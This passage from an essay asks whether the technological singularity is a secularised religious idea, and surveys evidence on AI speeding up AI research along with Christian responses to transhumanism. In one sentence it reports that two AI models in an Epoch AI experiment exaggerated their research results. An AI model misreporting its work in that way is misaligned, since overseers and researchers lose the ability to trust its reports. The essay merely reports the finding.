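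This is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show an intelligence explosion. People directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant, and one doubling of speed may or may not be followed by another. METR saw no sign of serious obstacles in the next twelve months but had little confidence in that finding, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the evidence might show others how to go faster.

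Models have done worse when they had to come up with the ideas themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped promising ideas early and stopped with more than half their budget unspent.

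This result is evidence against the claim that current models can replace researchers, but not against METR's finding, since an assistant can save a great deal of time without having an original idea. The experiment covered only two papers, and the models are improving quickly. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October.

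The futurist Ramez Naam has tried to estimate both the numerator and the denominator of Bostrom's fraction. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He admits that he could be wrong, as many forecasters have been about AI, and better data on how fast the problems get harder could change his answer considerably.

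### Public fear

The researchers' fear reached a much wider public in September 2026. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios, and pop singers were writing about it. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun suggested that anger about data centres had merged with the older worry about losing control of AI. Some of the angriest critics still think extinction is a distraction. Solnit reports that her friends in the climate movement would rather talk about the gas that power stations already burn for AI.

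In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad from AI at 5 percent. Someone who accepted that figure would expect humanity to survive but could still reasonably be very worried.

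## Whether the singularity is a religious idea in secular form

Critics often say that people who expect superhuman machines, whether with hope or fear, have a religion without knowing it. They can mean that the singularity resembles the end of the world as religions describe it, that the idea descends from Christian teaching about that end, or that it does for its believers what religion does for others, such as consoling them about death.

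Each claim needs its own evidence. A resemblance means little unless the critic chose the features in advance and checked that other predictions of great change lack them. To show descent, the critic has to trace how the religious idea reached later writers, such as through books they read, and give some reason to think the singularity idea would have been different without it. To show that the singularity works as a religion, someone has to study the people who believe in it as well as the books. One claim can also be true without the others. For example, the weekend descends partly from the sabbath, but an atheist who takes Sunday off isn't religious for doing so.

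### Löwith and Blumenberg

Voegelin accused modern political movements of copying the Christian hope. The German philosopher Karl Löwith had already argued more carefully, in *Meaning in History* (1949), that the modern idea of progress descends from that hope. He worked backwards from the nineteenth century, through Marx, Comte, Voltaire, Joachim and Augustine, to the Bible. In his account, Greek historians thought that events rise and fall like everything else in nature, without history as a whole heading anywhere. Jews and Christians believed history had a direction because they expected God to complete it. Philosophers of progress later kept this expectation of fulfilment without the belief in God. Löwith thought they were not justified in keeping it, because nothing in the record of events points to a fulfilment.

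Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that the word "secularisation" implies an accusation of theft. When a state secularised a monastery, it took land from a known owner. Anyone who says modern thinkers secularised an idea should likewise have to identify the property and show that it belonged to Christians and that somebody took it.

Blumenberg thought Löwith could not show that the idea of progress came from Christian eschatology. In eschatology the end breaks into history from outside, while progress extends something already happening into the future. Christians had not always looked forward to the end, either. Tertullian wrote in about AD 197 that they prayed for its delay. Blumenberg also found a separate source for the idea of progress in early modern science, where astronomers needed observations collected over many generations.

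Blumenberg still had to explain why the grander theories of progress look so Christian. He argued that Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole is for. Modern thinkers could have said they didn't know, but they felt obliged to answer, so they stretched a modest idea about the growth of knowledge to cover all of history. Blumenberg called this giving of a new answer to an old question "reoccupation".

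This describes Kurzweil rather well. His chart of the computing speed a thousand dollars buys shows progress in the modest sense, which requires no theology. His prediction that the universe will wake up is an answer to the old question about the purpose of everything, and the chart cannot support it. Vinge is a harder case because he predicted a sudden break, which is how an eschaton arrives, but the break he predicted has a cause within history.

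The historian David Spadafora found that most eighteenth-century British writers on progress saw it as part of God's plan. One of them was Joseph Priestley, a chemist and minister who took the millennium seriously. Priestley held both the Christian hope and the hope of progress, so he did not need to secularise the Christian hope or replace it. He therefore does not fit easily into either Löwith's account or Blumenberg's.

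More recently, the scholar of religion Lorenz Trein has questioned the story that a religious age gave way to a secular one. He borrows the idea of "multiple temporalities" from the Norwegian historian Helge Jordheim. People living at the same time can have quite different ideas of where history is going, and they often define their own against somebody else's. Both sides do this in arguments about the singularity. Bostrom avoided the word because it sounded millenarian, while the theologian Oliver Dürr calls transhumanist hope a "pseudo-eschatology". The approach is useful for describing such disputes, but it cannot show where a particular idea came from.

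### Kurzweil beside the rapture

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil's 2005 book with the work of three American evangelical authors, Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell, who may have sold over 100 million books between them. The closest match is Lindsey, who published *The Late Great Planet Earth* in 1970. Both he and Kurzweil expect enormous changes within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know beforehand. Lindsey's stages are the rapture, seven years of tribulation, and then the millennium and final revolt described in Revelation, after which Christ makes a new heaven and earth from the atoms of the old ones. Kurzweil's account also ends with a transformation of matter. He discusses a suggestion that advanced civilisations create a new universe and leave this one, which reminded Cole-Turner of the rapture.

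Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about the cause. In Lindsey's account, people decide little except whether to accept Jesus, and technology mostly makes things worse. In Kurzweil's, human technology starts the process and superhuman intelligence takes over. Cole-Turner also finds Kurzweil's confidence in a happy outcome closer to Warren and Bell than to Lindsey, who describes a war between good and evil.

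The comparison is fair, but resemblances of this kind are easy to find and prove little. Lindsey promises believers new bodies that apparently let them eat without gaining weight, and Kurzweil forecast drugs that would do the same. This is no reason to think Kurzweil got the idea from Lindsey, since both were writing for Americans who liked food and wanted to be slim. People have also wanted to escape death for as long as they have left records, and the Babylonian hero Gilgamesh sought immortality long before Christianity existed.

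Stages are just as easy to find, because anyone who describes a large change has to say what comes before and after it. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, an entry in an online dictionary of apocalyptic movements, uses "technological millenarianism" for any belief that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of humanity. It compares the hopeful version to postmillennialism and the fearful one to apocalyptic thinking. That is reasonable, but if both outcomes count, the term excludes only people who expect technology to change fairly little. The entry also discusses the Y2K bug, which made old software confuse the year 2000 with 1900. Warnings about the bug gave a date and predicted a collapse, but the fault was real, and programmers spent years fixing it.

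Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, made a stricter comparison. He identified features shared by ancient Jewish and Christian texts, including Paul's letters and Revelation, and then looked for them in popular books on robotics. The ancient texts divide the world in two, and their writers feel alienated from the present half. They expect a new world that ends the division, where people will have purified bodies. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) finds these features in Moravec and Kurzweil. Both separate the mind from the body and resent the body's limits. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about dying. Both expect minds to live on as software in a virtual world.

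Geraci's definition fits both the ancient writers and the robotics books, partly because it does not specify what the two halves of the world are. The ancient writers felt alienated because wicked people prospered while good people suffered, and they expected God to reverse this. In the robotics books nobody is wicked, and the problem is that brains are slow and die. Geraci also notes exceptions, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

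### Where the idea came from

The historian David Noble made the broadest case that the idea descends from religion in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He began with the monasteries, and La Nación's *Magnifica Humanitas* recalls his evidence that Benedictine and Cistercian monks took up machinery in the belief that invention could bring people nearer to spiritual perfection. Noble traced similar beliefs through about a thousand years of writing by inventors and their admirers, including Francis Bacon, devout engineers in the American space programme and the founders of AI. He disapproved of this desire for transcendence because he thought it made engineers neglect people's needs.

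Noble showed that many inventors had religious motives, but not that technology depended on them. Chinese inventors produced printing, gunpowder and the compass without the Christian hope of recovering the perfection Adam lost.

Geraci addresses this weakness by studying Japan, where people welcomed robots without expecting to turn into software. When factories installed their first robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928, some visitors prayed to a golden automaton that resembled a Buddhist statue. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he meant that everything does. Geraci concludes that a country's religion affects what its people expect of machines. The examples support him, but he compares books by a few Western enthusiasts with customs in Japanese factories, and the two countries he knows best differ in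 many ways besides religion.

Individual cases give better evidence of religious influence, and they differ. Tipler took the name of his Omega Point from Teilhard. Julian Huxley, who introduced Teilhard's book to English readers, also popularised the word "transhumanism". Kurzweil's epochs follow much the same order as Teilhard's matter, life and mind, though he doesn't say where he got them. But nobody has found a theological source for Good's argument, which starts from the fact that designing machines is an intellectual activity.

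Huxley was also a president of the British Eugenics Society, and another theory traces these ideas to eugenics. *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, groups transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism comes from Fedorov and his successors. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to future generations. Gebru and Torres trace the people, money and ideas these movements share. They argue that the movements inherited the goal of improving the human stock from twentieth-century eugenics, and that this goal now drives companies to build machines that can do everything people can, at the expense of people already alive. They also find parallels with religion, since many members expect either a paradise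 or an apocalypse.

James Hughes, a sociologist who had helped run the main transhumanist organisation, and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023, after Torres had begun using the acronym. They compared the theory to a conspiracy theory and complained that it left out socialists and religious believers within transhumanism. Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the seven groups disagree too much for one name to be useful.

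The critics have a point, because Yudkowsky now wants a treaty to stop the machines that other people on the list are building. But the overlap is real, since he, Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg all argued with one another among the Extropians in the 1990s. Eugenics and Christian hope also sometimes went together. In the nineteenth century, as CDAMM describes, John Humphrey Noyes matched couples in his Oneida Community for their spiritual and physical qualities to breed better people.

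Even if all these theories about the idea's religious origins were correct, the singularity could still happen. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who gave such theories the name "big bang", disliked them partly because they reminded him of Genesis, but Lemaître was broadly right.

The origins of a belief matter more when little else supports it. If people would believe something whether or not it was true, because it comforts them, their belief is no evidence for it. This is a good reason to be wary of Kurzweil's expectation that he will recreate his father, but it doesn't justify ignoring a measurement of how fast AI models are improving, since a researcher who dreaded the result would get the same number.

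### What belief does for people

The Protestant theologian Paul Tillich called whatever matters most to a person that person's "ultimate concern". In *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, DeLashmutt (2006) argues that information technology is the ultimate concern of Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler. He calls their view "techno-theology" because they look to machines to save both the individual and the cosmos. He first thought their main mistake was reducing a person to a pattern that could run on any machine, but he came to think that expecting technology to give life its final meaning was a more serious one.

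DeLashmutt accepts wonder at technology and borrows an example from Tillich, who thought it right to feel awe at a great ship. The feeling goes wrong when people admire the ship by itself and forget those who built it and sail it. This sensible warning also applies to anyone who talks about what "AI wants" while ignoring the company that trains it. But DeLashmutt studied three authors, so his evidence covers what they offered, not what readers took from it, and many people may have read Kurzweil mainly for his charts.

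Opinion surveys reach the readers, but their questions are usually too limited. In a Swiss survey, 45 percent of internet users expected a superintelligence, which is far too many people to be a sect. But people can expect something, such as the continued shrinking of glaciers, without making a religion of it. To find out whether the belief works as a religion, a researcher would have to ask whether it eases people's fear of death or changes how they spend their time and money.

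Spending is a better guide to what people believe, and it suggests that strong belief is rare. CDAMM reports that by 2014, 250 bodies had been frozen in the United States in the hope of revival, and another 1,500 people had arranged to be frozen. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to promote a god based on AI. He closed it after a few years and later announced that he was reviving it.

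The belief clearly did more for some individuals, such as the young Yudkowsky, who found a meaning for his life in it.

### Revised or only postponed?

Cole-Turner points out that a prediction measured in decades, unlike a vaguer hope, can be tested within the lifetimes of the people who heard it. Lindsey reasoned that the last events could take place within a generation, or about forty years, of the founding of Israel in 1948. When 1988 passed, he allowed for a longer generation. Warren says the timing is none of our business, and Bell holds that heaven is already close by. Cole-Turner sees both positions as adjustments to the failure of such dates. The first Christians had made a similar adjustment. In 2012, Cole-Turner left open whether believers in the singularity would have to make one too.

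Some forecasters wait until a predicted date has passed, then name a later one and change nothing else. Others say what they got wrong, and their new date is sometimes earlier than the old one.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it between fifteen and twenty-five years after the prediction. Experts did this as much as amateurs, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. This is what one would expect if forecasters had for decades been choosing dates close enough to be exciting but too distant to embarrass them soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters predict that human-level AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no sign of it.

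More recent forecasts have moved in both directions. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when there would be an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task. The combined answer was 2060 in their 2022 survey and 2047 a year later. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. That December, it put the full automation of coding about three years later than its earlier model had, mainly because its researchers now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. This is an ordinary revision, made for a reason that other people can dispute.

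Kurzweil did neither. He kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, although neither computing nor brain science had advanced as he expected. If the date had followed from his argument, it should have moved when parts of the argument failed. His timing has turned out better than his reasoning would suggest, through either judgment or luck. But the date hasn't receded, since it was thirty years away in 1999 and is three years away now.

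A forecast with a stated mechanism can be tested in ways that a religious doctrine cannot. Tipler's theory, for example, required the universe to collapse, which astronomers could check, whereas no astronomical observation could count against the belief that God will raise the dead.

Still, this does not separate religion from futurism, because some religious claims can be tested and some claims about the singularity cannot. William Miller's prediction failed as openly as any forecast. Paul told the Corinthians that their faith was worthless if Christ had not risen, so he at least thought it depended on whether an event had happened. Altman, by contrast, claims that we are already past the event horizon but does not specify what would show that we are not.

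### Christian responses

Catholic authorities addressed transhumanism twice in 2026. The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, published the first text, *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), in March with Leo XIV's approval. The document describes transhumanism as a quest for "immanent immortality" and calls the presumption behind it naive and arrogant. It also rejects posthumanism, by which it means the wish to dissolve the boundary between people and machines, as escapism. Its main objection is that each person receives life as a gift and then has to live it out, whereas transhumanists treat life as something to design. According to Mares (2026), the commission also warned that people who trust technology completely may replace the living God with a "virtual God".

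This part of the argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that the Christian hope is genuine, because a counterfeit is a copy of something genuine. The theologians also give a reason that does not depend on faith. They write that the dream of enhancement is about individuals improving their own lives, while the market decides who can afford to.

Leo's gentler encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May. He contrasts the Tower of Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls under Nehemiah, in which all the people took part. Secolo d'Italia's *Tra Babele e Gerusalemme* (2026) quotes him recognising in the promises of transhumanism a desire that Christians share, for a fuller life less exposed to weakness and suffering. But he says that the Incarnation, in which God took on a human body, opens a different way. La Nación reports a more practical worry, that once people see being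 human as a defect to correct, they may find it easy to accept that some lives are less useful and that progress requires sacrifices. Gebru and Torres have a similar fear, for reasons unrelated to the Incarnation.

Rowlands (2026), a theologian who spoke at the launch of the encyclical, said that these ideologies present overcoming human limits as a "saving" goal. She answered that people learn compassion and generosity partly through their limits. This matches most people's experience, but it is a little hard to reconcile with Paul's promise that Christians will have bodies that do not decay. If limits are good for us, it is not obvious why anyone should want to lose them at the resurrection. One answer is Warren's view that life on earth is a rehearsal where people form the character they will need in heaven. On that view, transhumanists are mistaken to want the new body before they have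 formed that character.

Some critics thought Leo had focused on the wrong problem. The Immanent Frame, a blog about religion and public life, reports that the political writer Yuval Levin found the encyclical's definition of AI too narrow and dismissive. Leo lists what machines lack, including human relationships and spiritual life. But a machine without a spiritual life could still take over people's work and decisions, whether or not anyone believes in transhumanism.

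Other Christians are more welcoming. Pannenberg liked much of Tipler's work, and Christian and Mormon transhumanists now have their own associations. In *Transhumanism and Catholic Social Teaching*, Jenkins (2025) used Teilhard to argue that theologians can be open to development through technology, then offered an ethical critique of transhumanism.

Delio, a Franciscan sister, defends Teilhard most forcefully. In the National Catholic Reporter, she agrees with Leo that love depends on our being finite and that people are more than data. But she disputes his assumption that human nature is fixed, so that technology can only serve or threaten it. She thinks humanity is still evolving, partly through technology. In an essay for the Center for Christogenesis, she argues that the threshold Leo sees as Babel is a stage in the continuing birth of Christ, and that to fear it is to fear where Christ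 is leading.

That welcome does not extend to every machine engineers might build. The same essay argues that Teilhard's Omega Point is not a technological singularity in the transhumanists' sense, because Omega is a personal centre of love and does not replace biological humanity. Teilhard's reader therefore still has to judge whether a given machine brings people together or displaces them. Leo raises much the same question when he asks what we are building.
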